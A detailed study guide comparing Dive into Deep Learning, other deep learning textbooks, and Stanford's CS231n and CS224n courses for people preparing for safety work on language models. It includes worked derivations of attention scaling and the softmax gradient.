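The book is no longer updated often. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Releases*, the first preview of version 1.0 revised every topic up to transformers and added material on GPT-3 and other large models. piwheels' *d2l*, a list of the helper package's versions, dates that preview to July 2022. A beta version that December added reinforcement learning. The final version, 1.0.3, came out on 18 August 2023, and GitPedia's *D2l en* still listed it as the latest release in June 2026. The language chapters had their last major revision earlier, in version 0.17, around the middle of 2021.

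The public repository has also had little recent activity. Good First Issue's *d2l-ai/d2l-en* dates the repository's last change to August 2024 and listed 181 open issues in December 2025, up from 160 in Ecosyste.ms' *d2l-ai/d2l-en* that May.

The website, however, is newer than the releases. It has rewritten transformer sections, such as *The Transformer Block*, and attention is now in chapter 10. The chapter numbers below follow version 1.0.3, which readers can download as a PDF.

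### Which chapters to read

The page counts come from the table of contents of *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the ratings are for someone preparing for safety work on language models.

| Chapters | Pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Introduction | 31 | Skippable |
| 2 Preliminaries | 55 | Needed early |
| 3–5 Linear and multilayer networks | 135 | Needed early |
| 6 Builders' guide | 29 | Needed early |
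| 7–8 Convolutional networks | 98 | Skippable, except residual connections |
| 9–10 Recurrent networks | 91 | Skippable, except language models, padding and masked losses |
| 11 Attention and transformers | 64 | Needed early |
| 12 Optimization | 86 | Useful later |
| 13 Computational performance | 49 | Useful later |
| 14 Computer vision | 106 | Skippable |
| 15 Language pretraining | 57 | Useful later |
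| 16 Language applications | 40 | Skippable |
| 17 Reinforcement learning | 17 | Useful later |
| 18 Gaussian processes, 20 Generative adversarial networks | 49 | Skippable |
| 19 Hyperparameter optimization | 56 | Useful later |
| 21 Mathematics appendix | 148 | Statistics and information theory early, the rest for reference |
| 22 Tools appendix | 44 | Useful later |

The preliminaries are worth reading slowly. They cover summing an array without dropping a dimension, which prevents Karpathy's `keepdim` bug. They also explain how to detach a result so that no gradient flows back through it. Writing the DPO loss by hand requires something similar for the frozen reference model.

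Chapter 4 covers two subjects that Howard and Ng treat informally, the repeated use of one test set and the mismatch between training data and real use. It also gives a systematic fix for mismatch, which Ng does not, but only for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. The fix weights each training example by how common its kind is in real use relative to the training data. If 90% of the training prompts are about poems and 10% about business plans, but users ask about both equally, each poem gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each business plan a weight of 5. In the flattery experiment the training set has no business plans, so reweighting can't help, and the student can only measure how far the training carries over to them.

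A few sections of the recurrent chapters are worth reading. One introduces perplexity, a measure papers often report, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. Karpathy's table of letter pairs has a loss of 2.45, which gives a perplexity of about 11.6, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a uniform choice among 12 characters. Another section trains a translation model on sentences of unequal length and leaves the padding out of the loss. Restricting the loss to a chat model's answers works the same way.

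Chapters 12 and 13 can wait until a training run goes wrong or no longer fits on one GPU. The sections on Adam and learning-rate schedules are the most useful for fine-tuning. Much of the rest of chapter 12 covers convex functions, and their theory guarantees little about neural networks.

The language pretraining chapter explains byte pair encoding, but it has 21 pages on BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and the next chapter has 11 more on fine-tuning it. Chapter 11 covers decoder-only transformers such as GPT in about three pages, although almost all modern language models are decoder-only, according to William Held's slides for a spring 2026 deep learning course at Georgia Tech. The BERT code may also have a fault, since Dive into Deep Learning's *Issues* includes a January 2024 report that its function for the missing-word loss seems wrong.

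The release notes mention ChatGPT when introducing the reinforcement learning chapter, but the chapter covers value iteration and Q-learning. In their basic forms, these methods need a stored value for every situation. For a chat model, a situation is all the text so far, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens. The chapter is a good introduction to reward and return, but it doesn't explain how developers train assistants.

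### Multi-head attention from text to exercises

Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Head Attention* shows how the book works at its best. It opens with the reason for having several heads: one might follow connections between nearby words while another follows distant ones. Then it gives the mathematics, which in simpler symbols is:

$$u_i = f(A_i q,\ B_i k,\ C_i v), \qquad \text{output} = D\,[u_1;\ u_2;\ \dots;\ u_n].$$

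Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are a query, a key and a value, and $f$ is the attention calculation. Head $i$ has three matrices of its own, $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$, and produces the vector $u_i$. The square brackets join the vectors from all $n$ heads end to end, and the matrix $D$ mixes the result.

The code looks different because it has only one matrix for all the queries. In the forum thread *Multi-Head Attention*, a reader asks in Chinese why there isn't one for each head. The single matrix contains the heads' smaller matrices stacked together, and the program separates the heads afterwards by rearranging the array. The section's test has 2 sequences of 4 queries, a width of 100 and 5 heads, so each head gets 20 numbers per query.

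| Step | Shape of the queries |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the query matrix | 2 × 4 × 100 |
| Split each vector among the heads | 2 × 4 × 5 × 20 |
| Swap the query and head dimensions | 2 × 5 × 4 × 20 |
| Merge the first two dimensions | 10 × 4 × 20 |

The program can now run attention on all ten sets at once. A student who skips the swap and reshapes straight from 2 × 4 × 100 to 2 × 5 × 4 × 20 gets an array of the right size with the wrong contents, because the first head receives four slices of the first token instead of one slice of each token. The test wouldn't catch this mistake because it feeds in arrays of ones and checks only the shape of the output. Readers should add their own test that switches off dropout (which sets some numbers to zero at random) and changes the padding in the keys and values. The output should stay the same, but with this mistake it changes because some heads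 attend to the padding.

The first of the two exercises is to plot each head's attention weights. The plot is uninformative on the test data because all the keys are identical, so every head spreads its attention evenly over the non-padding tokens. It is much more informative on the translation model that readers train two sections later.

The second exercise is to design an experiment that measures a head's importance, so that engineers can remove the less important heads and speed up the model. Interpretability researchers study nearly the same question for different reasons. One method is to replace a head's output with its average over many inputs and measure how much the loss rises on held-out text. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so Howard's warning about trying too many things applies.

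A reader who works through all this is well prepared for the arithmetic of the steering exercise. To average activations without the padding, a student needs the test's `valid_lens` argument, which records how many tokens in each sequence are real. But the section never loads a pretrained model. Chapter 6 covers custom layers and access to parameters, but the table of contents lists nothing on hooks.

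The residual stream in version 1.0 of Dive into Deep Learning also works differently from GPT-2's. Version 1.0 follows the original 2017 transformer and normalizes the stream after each addition, so the next normalization rescales any steering vector that a student adds. The rewritten online text is closer to current models in at least one respect, because in *Encoders, Decoders, and Cross-Attention* readers start with a transformer that attends only to earlier tokens and turn it into a BERT-style one by removing the mask.

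### The helper library

The authors collect code that they use repeatedly in a package called `d2l`. Since version 1.0 its main parts have been three classes: `Module` for the model, its loss and its optimizer, `DataModule` for the data, and `Trainer` for the training loop. Later chapters can then train a model in one line, `trainer.fit(model, data)`, which stands for roughly this:

```python
for epoch in range(max_epochs):
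    for X, Y in train_batches:
        loss = loss_function(model(X), Y)
        optimizer.zero_grad()     # clear the old gradients
        loss.backward()           # compute the new ones
        optimizer.step()          # update the parameters
```

Chapter 3 covers these steps, so someone who reads in order will have seen them. Someone who skips ahead to transformers could finish that chapter without learning that PyTorch needs its gradients reset. The attention class also hides details. The masking is inside `d2l.DotProductAttention`, and the code doesn't show the shape of the matrices because it uses PyTorch's "lazy" layers, which work out their own input size.

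The d2l package is also a poor foundation for research code. It is from 2023, and *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that code in the print edition may stop working with later versions of PyTorch. The best remedy is to rewrite a few notebooks in plain PyTorch, specifying every layer's input and output sizes.

### What is missing and where to find it

Version 1.0.3 covers pretraining but not the post-training that produces an assistant. Revisions to the website may fill some of these gaps, so it's worth checking the current contents first.

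- **Instruction tuning.** The book fine-tunes BERT to label text but never trains a model to answer requests. Karpathy's nanochat and Zhu's short course both cover this.
- **Learning from preferences.** The appendix covers KL divergence and maximum likelihood, but there are no reward models and no DPO. Lambert's book is the natural next step.
- **Evaluating chat models.** Chapter 10 scores translations with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases they share with a reference translation. That works badly for flattery, where there is no reference answer to match. The appendix on confidence intervals and hypothesis tests still applies, and the Inspect framework can run the evaluation.
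- **Current open-weight models.** The newest language models in the release notes are from 2022. Karpathy's GPT-2 video shows how to load released weights into one's own code, and the Hugging Face courses cover newer models. For reading activations, TransformerLens is the better tool.

### A path of about 60 hours

This route covers about 300 of the book's roughly 1,150 pages. The hours are estimates for someone who runs the notebooks and does one or two exercises per section.

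| Sections (version 1.0.3) | Subject | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 2.3–2.6 | Arrays, linear algebra, gradients, probability | 8 |
| 3.1–3.2, 3.4–3.6 | Linear regression, the training loop, generalization | 6 |
| 4.1, 4.4, 4.6–4.7 | Softmax, cross-entropy, test sets, distribution shift | 6 |
| 5.1–5.3, 5.5–5.6, 6.1–6.2, 6.6–6.7 | Multilayer networks, backpropagation, modules, GPUs | 7 |
| 8.6.1–8.6.2, 9.2–9.3, 10.5, 10.7.5 | Residual connections, language models, padding, masked loss | 5 |
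| 11.1, 11.3, 11.5–11.7, 11.9 | Attention, the transformer, large-scale pretraining | 15 |
| 12.4–12.5, 12.10–12.11 | Minibatches, Adam, learning-rate schedules | 3 |
| 21.10–21.11 | Confidence intervals, KL divergence | 4 |
| No reading | A decoder-only transformer in plain PyTorch, without `d2l` | 6 |

People who have finished Karpathy's series can skip most of this and read only chapters 4 and 11 and the appendix sections, which takes perhaps 20 hours. For everyone else, the last six hours matter most because they are the only ones spent writing code from an empty file. They can check the result against GPT-2 Small's released weights, as Karpathy did, after moving layer normalization to its position in GPT-2.

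## Deep learning textbooks as references

A student in the middle of an experiment more often needs a quick answer to one question, such as why a formula contains a square root, than a 60-hour reading plan. Besides *Dive into Deep Learning*, a self-learner is likely to own or download one of five books.

The oldest of these textbooks is *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) and Bishop and Bishop's *Deep Learning* (2024) are newer general textbooks. Sebastian Raschka's *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (2024) and Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) focus on language models.

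| Book | Level | Current version | Transformers | Post-training | Exercises | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Graduate | 2016 | None | None | None at chapter ends | Yes, in a browser |
| Prince | Undergraduate, with little mathematics | 2023 in print; online files changed in 2026 | One chapter | No chapter | Problems and Python notebooks | Yes, as a PDF |
| Bishop and Bishop | Undergraduate or postgraduate | 2024 | One chapter | No chapter | Problems at chapter ends | Yes, in a browser |
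| Raschka | Python programmers | 2024 | Most of the book | Supervised fine-tuning | Coding tasks with solutions | Only the code |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Undergraduate | Draft of 19 August 2026 | One long chapter | One chapter | Yes, with more in the latest draft | Yes, as a PDF |

### The general textbooks

Goodfellow's book opens with chapters on linear algebra, probability, numerical computation and the basics of machine learning. These are still useful, as are its chapters on regularization and optimization. But the book came out a year before the transformer, so it covers recurrent networks for language instead.

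Prince's book is the easiest of the general ones to start with. It has 496 pages and moves from supervised learning through shallow networks to deep ones. The print edition costs $90, but the PDF is free under a Creative Commons licence. Endemann (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison guide to the book, recommends it for newer topics such as transformers and double descent, where a model's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. Endemann argues that almost anyone can now run a model in a few lines of code, so experts differ from novices in being able to predict how a model will behave in different circumstances. The book's last chapter, on ethics, discusses value alignment.

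Bishop and Bishop wrote *Deep Learning* for a two-semester course or for self-study, and include an introduction to probability. They explain difficult ideas several times, in words, diagrams, formulae and pseudo-code, so readers who want runnable code will have to write it. The University of Cambridge's library reading list *Signal Processing and Pattern Classification* links to the full text online, with a warning that the browser reader may be inconvenient. People working alone also need answers to the problems, and a 2025 Russian edition of the book includes the author's solutions.

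Teachers don't agree on a single best book, but they prefer the recent ones. *Online educational resources about deep learning*, a list for a course at KTH in Stockholm, calls Prince's book very readable and suggests that the Bishops' might currently be the best supplement. It lists Goodfellow's book after those two and *Dive into Deep Learning*.

### The language model books

Raschka's book covers much of the same ground as Karpathy's last videos, for people who would rather read. Readers implement attention and a GPT-2-style model in plain PyTorch, then load OpenAI's released weights into it. They fine-tune the model first to recognise spam and then to follow instructions. The instruction chapter uses a dataset of 1,100 examples and has a second language model score the answers, which is close to the design of the flattery experiment. An appendix adds LoRA. The book stops before preference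 training, so it won't help with the DPO loss.

Jurafsky and Martin's draft is the best reference of the five for safety work on language models. It assumes basic probability, linear algebra and Python, and readers can treat the eight chapters of the first volume as a complete course. The volume starts with tokens and with models that count word sequences, which students can work out by hand. It then builds through logistic regression, embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and neural networks to transformers, pretraining and post-training.

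Jurafsky and Martin's account of the transformer also suits the steering exercise. Their August 2025 draft describes the layers in terms of the residual stream, places normalization where GPT-2 does, and gives the shape of every matrix.

The draft's interpretability chapter is about half finished, and the one on agents (language models that take actions) hasn't been written yet. Jurafsky and Martin decline to say when the book will be done.

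Chapter numbers also change between drafts, so a reader should note the draft's date as well as the chapter. *llm post training*, slides from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, cites chapter 9 for post-training, but in the August 2026 draft post-training has moved to chapter 8 and chapter 9 is about models like BERT.

### Books on post-training

The August 2025 version of Jurafsky and Martin's post-training chapter is a good example of what a textbook can add to a tutorial. It has several pages on where the examples for supervised fine-tuning come from, including an experiment in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset was enough to make the model substantially less harmful.

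They also explain how to test whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general. One large collection has about 1,600 datasets, 25 of which test whether one sentence follows from another. Holding out one of those 25 is a weak test of general ability, because the model has trained on the other 24. The usual remedy is to sort the datasets into groups of similar ones, 76 for this collection, and hold out a whole group. Similarly, a student who trains a model on flattering comments about poems shouldn't count a test on song lyrics as a test on a new subject.

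The chapter's introduction is less reliable on DPO. It describes preference training, with DPO as one of two examples, as training a separate model to judge answers and then using that model to fine-tune the original model. DPO needs no separate judge, so someone who reads only the opening pages will misunderstand it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is free online, is the better reference for the DPO loss. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture on the same site, is a quicker place to start and opens with a history of language models up to the agents of 2025.

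No Starch Press released a sample chapter of its forthcoming *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) in June. The chapter explains supervised fine-tuning starting from the training objective, and covers memory limits and synthetic data. It includes the unqualified claim that 1,000 carefully chosen examples will outperform 10,000 mediocre ones. This common advice is often right, but the result depends on the task and on how bad the mediocre examples are. The 500 safety examples support the weaker claim that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour. It is too early to recommend this book over Lambert's.

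### Following one question through three books

A reader may wonder why the attention formula divides the scores at all, and why it divides them by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the square root of the key vector's dimension.

Goodfellow's book doesn't cover attention scaling because it predates the 2017 transformer paper that introduced it. Its section on the softmax function does give useful background, explaining that softmax saturates when its inputs are very far apart. One output gets close to 1, the others get close to 0, and small changes in the inputs stop mattering.

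In their August 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin answer the first half of the question in two sentences, explaining that a dot product can be arbitrarily large and that exponentiating large numbers can cause numerical problems and the loss of gradients during training. The explanation is correct, but it would justify dividing by almost any large number.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Scoring Functions* explains why attention divides the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$ by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has mean 0 and variance $d$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1.

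The book leaves readers to fill in the steps. Each product $q_i k_i$ has mean 0, because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. Its variance is therefore the mean of its square:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q_i k_i) = \mathbb{E}[q_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[k_i^2] = 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

The variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(q \cdot k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(q_i k_i) = d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{d}{d} = 1.$$

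In GPT-2 Small, each head has 64-dimensional keys, so a typical unscaled score is about 8 away from zero. The table shows three tokens with raw scores of 8, 0 and −8. The last column gives the rate at which the top token's weight changes with its raw score. For a weight $p$, that rate is $p(1-p)$ divided by the number used to scale down the score.

| Divide by | Scores | Attention weights | Gradient for the top token |
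|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 8, 0, −8 | 0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| √64 = 8 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.125, 0, −0.125 | 0.38, 0.33, 0.29 | 0.004 |

Without scaling, one token gets nearly all the attention weight before the model has learned anything, and the gradient that could correct this is about 80 times smaller than when dividing by the square root. Dividing by 64 instead makes the head give every token nearly the same weight, and the gradient shrinks again.

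Two blog posts fill in the same argument. *Why we need to divide by √d_k in attention* (2026) gives the derivation step by step, but its example uses scores of 100, −50 and −50. Under the same assumptions, scores would be that far apart only if the keys had about 5,000 dimensions. *why scale the scaled attention* has a more realistic example, which multiplies four scores by 8, which happens to be √d_k for GPT-2. The largest weight rises from about 0.37 to 0.95, and each weight becomes 5 to 43 times less sensitive to its own score.

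Readers can check the variance themselves in three lines:

```python
q = torch.randn(10_000, 64)
k = torch.randn(10_000, 64)
print((q * k).sum(dim=1).var())   # close to 64
```

The argument is weaker than its algebra suggests. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) presents small gradients only as the suspected reason. The entries of $q$ and $k$ are roughly independent when training starts, but training makes some queries match some keys, so the variance of a trained model's scores can be quite different. The scaling also controls only the scores that go into the softmax. *Almost-scaled dot-product attention*, from the chip company Graphcore's research team, argues that attention as a whole still isn't properly scaled, and that this is a good thing. For example, a head that averages 100 independent values equally turns a variance of 1 into 0.01.

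*Dive into Deep Learning* gives the best answer of the three because it explains the square root. But it mentions only that the inputs to the exponential need to stay under control, and Jurafsky and Martin's remark about gradients completes the explanation. Checking both takes about ten minutes.

### Reading through or looking up

Most researchers who advise newcomers would have them use textbooks to look things up. Nanda wants people entering interpretability to spend at most about 200 working hours on the basics, which include coding a transformer and learning the field's main techniques, before they start small projects. He warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, and the warning applies equally well to textbooks. At five pages an hour, a realistic pace for someone who does the exercises, the Bishops' 607-page textbook would take about 120 hours, more than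 half of Nanda's limit, and many of those hours would go to models that generate images.

One reason to read *Deep Learning* in order is that each chapter builds on the ones before, so someone who starts with the material on attention may run into ideas and notation from 300 pages earlier. The book can still work as a reference for people who know the basics. Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), in *Machine Learning in Physics*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course, point students to chapter 12 alone for the lecture on transformers.

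To use a textbook as a reference, students also need to know what to look up. A student who sees held-out error rise as they train larger models might conclude that larger models are worse and stop increasing the size. The error may fall again at larger sizes, a pattern called double descent, but a student who has never heard of it has no reason to search for it. Reading a short book from beginning to end is a quick way to learn which questions to ask. *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (Fleuret, 2024) deliberately covers only the background needed to understand a few important models, and readers downloaded the free PDF more than 500,000 times in its first year.

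For the three sample tasks, a sensible compromise is to read the transformer and post-training chapters of Jurafsky and Martin carefully and consult everything else when a problem comes up. People who learn by writing code can work through Raschka instead.

Textbooks contain mistakes as well. When Jurafsky and Martin had Claude Opus 5 check the first eight chapters of a draft that teachers had used for years, it found a lot of bugs. If an equation doesn't match a reader's own calculation, a second book or a few lines of code will usually show which is wrong.

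## Stanford's CS231n on vision and CS224n on language

People who learn from a textbook have to choose what to build and judge the result themselves, while university students get assignments with tests and a graded project. Stanford publishes much of this material for two well-known courses. CS231n teaches deep learning through computer vision (images and video), and CS224n teaches it through natural language processing, or NLP (text). Both courses last ten weeks and ran in 2026, CS224n from January to March and CS231n from the end of March to June.

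### What outsiders can use

| | CS231n | CS224n |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 slides | Open for most lectures | Open for most lectures |
| Newest public recordings | Some from spring 2025 | Spring 2024 |
| Assignments | Open handouts and starter code | Open handouts and starter code |
| Grading and feedback | Enrolled students only | Enrolled students only |

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) tell CS231n students in *Lecture 1* that recordings go to Canvas, the university's internal course site. Some of the previous year's lectures seem to be circulating publicly, since Hollywood Camera Work's *Photo Gallery*, a page on an unrelated site, lists the titles of six videos from spring 2025.

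Stanford links to public recordings of five editions of CS224n, the latest from spring 2024. Those lectures are recent enough for the fundamentals, but they predate DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 reasoning model that is on the 2026 reading list, so it makes sense to watch them with the 2026 slides open.

### CS231n in 2026

The spring 2026 edition of Stanford's *Schedule* lists 18 lectures. The ratings in the table are for someone preparing for safety work on language models.

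| Lectures | Subjects | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Skippable |
| 2–4 | Linear classifiers, softmax loss, optimizers, backpropagation | Needed early |
| 5–6 | Convolutional networks, transfer learning | Skippable |
| 7–8 | Recurrent networks; attention and transformers | Lecture 8 needed early |
| 9–10 | Object detection, visualizing networks, adversarial examples, video | Skippable, except adversarial examples |
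| 11 | Training on many GPUs | Useful later |
| 12–14 | Self-supervised learning, generative models, diffusion | For work on images |
| 15–17 | 3D vision, vision and language, world modeling | Lecture 16 for multimodal work |
| 18 | Human-centered AI | Skippable |

Most of CS231n is still about vision, but four of its 18 lectures are mainly about transformers, generative models or vision-language models, which take both images and text. That is more than in spring 2022, when the syllabus had one lecture on generative models and none on vision and language. Transformers have also moved up from lecture 11 to lecture 8. By 2025, Stanford's *Schedule* listed two lectures on generative models, one on vision and language, and one on robot learning. A lecture on world modeling replaced the robot learning one in 2026.

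CS231n's three assignments are worth 45% of the grade, and a midterm and a project make up the rest. Stanford's *Assignment 1* (2026) has five notebooks, in which students build a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training images, a softmax classifier, a two-layer network, a classifier on hand-designed image features, and a deeper network. The second assignment in past editions covered normalization, dropout and convolutional networks. According to Li and colleagues, the third will include a model that draws emojis from text descriptions. Stanford's *Assignment 3* (2025) shows how much the course has changed, with exercises on captioning images with a transformer, on diffusion, and on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions.

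Stanford expects students to be comfortable with derivatives and matrix notation from the start. Howard teaches both along the way, so his course is easier for anyone who has forgotten them.

### The gradient of the softmax loss

The exercise in CS231n that matters most for language model work is in the first assignment, where students write a softmax classifier and its gradient in NumPy. The classifier multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score $s_k$ for each class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the right class is $c$, the loss is

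$$L = -\log p_c = -s_c + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $s_k$ is −1 if $k$ is the right class and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the derivative of the second term is $e^{s_k}$ divided by the sum, which is just $p_k$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,x^\top,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Karpathy's students reach the first formula in the makemore videos.

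Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the input, a picture of a cat, has two features, $x = (1, 2)$. The weights are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −1) for frog.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Exponential of the score | 2.718 | 7.389 | 0.368 |
| Probability | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for the score | −0.741 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
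| Gradient for the two weights | (−0.741, −1.481) | (0.705, 1.411) | (0.035, 0.070) |

The model wrongly gives "dog" the highest score, and the loss is 1.349. Gradient descent raises the cat's score, lowers the dog's by nearly as much and barely changes the frog's. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.880.

If the student forgets to subtract the label and uses $p$ alone as the gradient, all three scores go down, but the dog's goes down most, so the loss still falls, from 1.349 to 1.202. The loss curve would make the code look correct. With more steps on this picture, the loss would level off near $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the loss for guessing evenly among three classes.

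A numerical check catches the bug. Raising the cat's second weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss to about 1.334, a rate of about −1.48 per unit. The correct formula gives −1.481 and the buggy one gives +0.519. Adding up the gradients for the three scores also reveals the bug. They should sum to zero because the probabilities and the label both sum to 1, but the buggy gradients sum to 1.

Deriving this gradient is useful even though PyTorch computes it correctly. PyTorch differentiates whatever loss the student wrote, including a wrong one, and only someone who knows what the gradient should look like will notice the mistake. In the flattery experiment, the student restricts the loss to the assistant's tokens, so the gradient for the scores at the user's tokens should be exactly zero. If it is $p - y$ there, the restriction isn't working. The formula also applies to DPO, because the loss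 for one pair of answers is a two-class softmax loss whose scores are β times each answer's log-ratio. The factor of 0.48 in the earlier DPO example is this gradient.

### CS224n in 2026

CS224n students derive the same gradient, also with three classes, in Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 2* (2026). The two courses have less in common after that, as CS224n's 19 lectures cover foundations for about two and a half weeks and then turn to large language models.

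| Lectures | Subjects |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | History of NLP; word vectors |
| 3–5 | Backpropagation; language models and recurrent networks; transformers |
| 6 | How to plan a final project |
| 7–9 | Pretraining; post-training; prompting and LoRA |
| 10–13 | Agents; evaluation; two lectures on reasoning |
| 14–15 | Guest lectures on tokenization and interpretability |
| 16 | Social impacts and risks |
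| 17–18 | Guest lectures on multimodal models and on LoRA |
| 19 | Open questions |

Yang and Choi, in *Introduction and the History of NLP*, describe the first of the four assignments as an easy on-ramp. The others are longer:

- **Assignment 2** covers the calculus of word vectors and the building of a small parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Students have to write their own linear and embedding layers instead of using PyTorch's.
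- **Assignment 3** covers attention and a GPT-2-style transformer.
- **Assignment 4** covers the evaluation of language models.

Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026) includes unit tests that run on a laptop, so people outside the course can check their code as immediately as enrolled students can. Students write the feed-forward step, attention, the layer and the whole model in that order, then train the model for 100 batches. They can earn bonus points by finding three different changes that each lower the final loss further.

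The written half has a good question about why transformers need several heads. A head can average two tokens' values if its query matches both of their keys equally well. If each match scores 5, each token gets half the weight. But if one key becomes 50% longer, its score rises to 7.5 and its token gets about 92% of the weight. With two heads, each can copy a different value, and the average of their outputs stays close to an even mix. For interpretability researchers, this is a reason not to assume that one of two heads with similar jobs is redundant.

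### From parsing to language models

CS224n was quite different in 2019. Manning (2019) devoted a whole 70-minute lecture, *Dependency Parsing*, to parsing, and *CS 224n Assignment #3* had students build a neural parser. In 2021, the fourth of the five assignments was a machine translation system for Cherokee. 野猪佩奇996 (2022), a student blogging in Chinese, notes in *【CS224n】(assignment3)Dependency Parsing* that linguistics was already taking up less and less of the course.

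By 2026, CS224n no longer had a lecture on parsing. The parser is still the second half of assignment 2, which also includes the word vector calculus that used to be a separate assignment. Recurrent networks share one lecture with the basics of language modeling. The default final project changed from BERT in spring 2024 to GPT-2.

Yang (2026) explains in *Final Projects & Practical Tips* that until about 2018, a typical paper or student project proposed a better network design. Since then, most researchers have downloaded a large pretrained model, whose design is already fixed, and adapted or studied it. Her list of exciting topics for 2026 includes sycophancy (flattery), hallucination and what large models have learned. Many alignment researchers would list similar topics, which is a good reason to prefer a recent edition of the course to an old one.

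The parser, which accounts for 40 of its assignment's 68 points, is the least useful part of the 2026 course for a safety researcher. It does teach a habit that saves a lot of money on rented GPUs. Before the full training run, which takes up to 15 minutes, students are supposed to run the parser on a small subset of the data and compare the loss with the value given in the handout.

### Post-training, evaluation and interpretability

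CS224n's post-training lecture covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. Its suggested reading includes Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper and a study of how well openly available instruction datasets work. The next lecture adds LoRA. The two lectures cover what Karpathy's videos leave out, but no assignment requires students to train a chat model.

CS224n covers evaluation in a lecture and an assignment. In the lecture *Evaluation*, Hashimoto (2025) distinguished closed-ended tasks, which have a limited number of possible answers that a program can check, from open-ended ones. Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2025 Assignment 4* (2026), whose title still has the previous year's date, covers both. Students first test two models on 100 school mathematics problems by comparing each final number with the correct one. Then they write a prompt to try to raise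 one model's score and discuss why it did or didn't help. Students who try several prompts should hold back some problems for a final test, as Howard advises.

For the open-ended part, two models answer 30 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and a third model picks the better answer each time. Students read five of the pairs and count how often they disagree with the judge. They then plot the lengths of the preferred answers against the lengths of the rejected ones. If the preferred answers are consistently longer, the judge may be favoring length over quality. Researchers can run the same check on the judge in the flattery experiment in a few minutes.

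Thirty requests are enough for practice but too few to settle which model is better. If one model wins 18 of the 30, its win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 78%. Students have to say in the handout whether they trust the judge, but they don't have to report an interval. The last part of the assignment introduces red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its instructions. Outsiders would have to pay to query the course's models, but they could easily copy the design with open-weight ones.

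The interpretability lecture is less useful for the steering task than its title suggests. Been Kim's suggested reading for her guest lecture is about helping people learn from models, for example by teaching people concepts found inside the game-playing program AlphaZero, or by giving models new words for concepts. This is a different approach from mechanistic interpretability. None of the four assignments covers reading or changing a model's activations.

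### The minimal GPT-2 project

The final project is worth 49% of the grade. Students can propose their own or take the default one, which Yang says about half have chosen in the past. Stanford's *CS 224N*, a handout from a year with five assignments, sets out the default project in detail, and Yang's 2026 lecture describes the same plan.

Students get a partly written version of GPT-2 Small and fill in the masked attention, the transformer layer, the embeddings and a step of the Adam optimizer. A script compares the result with the version in Hugging Face's library, and students then load OpenAI's released weights. The handout describes the feed-forward network with ReLU, but GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, so the comparison should fail for students who follow the handout exactly.

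Students then fine-tune the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, once by training only a new final layer and once by training the whole model. The handout gives target accuracies for the development set, the held-out examples that students use while building the model.

| Dataset | Development examples | Final layer only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, five grades of sentiment | 1,101 | 46.2% | 51.3% |
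| Strongly positive or negative reviews | 245 | 86.1% | 97.6% |

If the two results on single sentences are independent, the 5-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. A student whose idea improves results on this dataset by 2 points could therefore be seeing chance variation.

The second half is open-ended and counts for most of the project grade. Students fine-tune the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one question paraphrases another, using about 141,500 training pairs. They also train it on 143 of Shakespeare's sonnets and have it complete 12 others from their first three lines. The automatic score for the sonnets measures how closely the characters match Shakespeare's lines, so a good but different poem would score badly. The handout therefore asks students to read the poems as well.

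Several of the suggested extensions are close to alignment research:

- **LoRA** lets students fine-tune a larger GPT-2 on the same hardware.
- **ReFT** trains small changes to the model's activations and leaves the weights frozen, which makes it a trained relative of steering.
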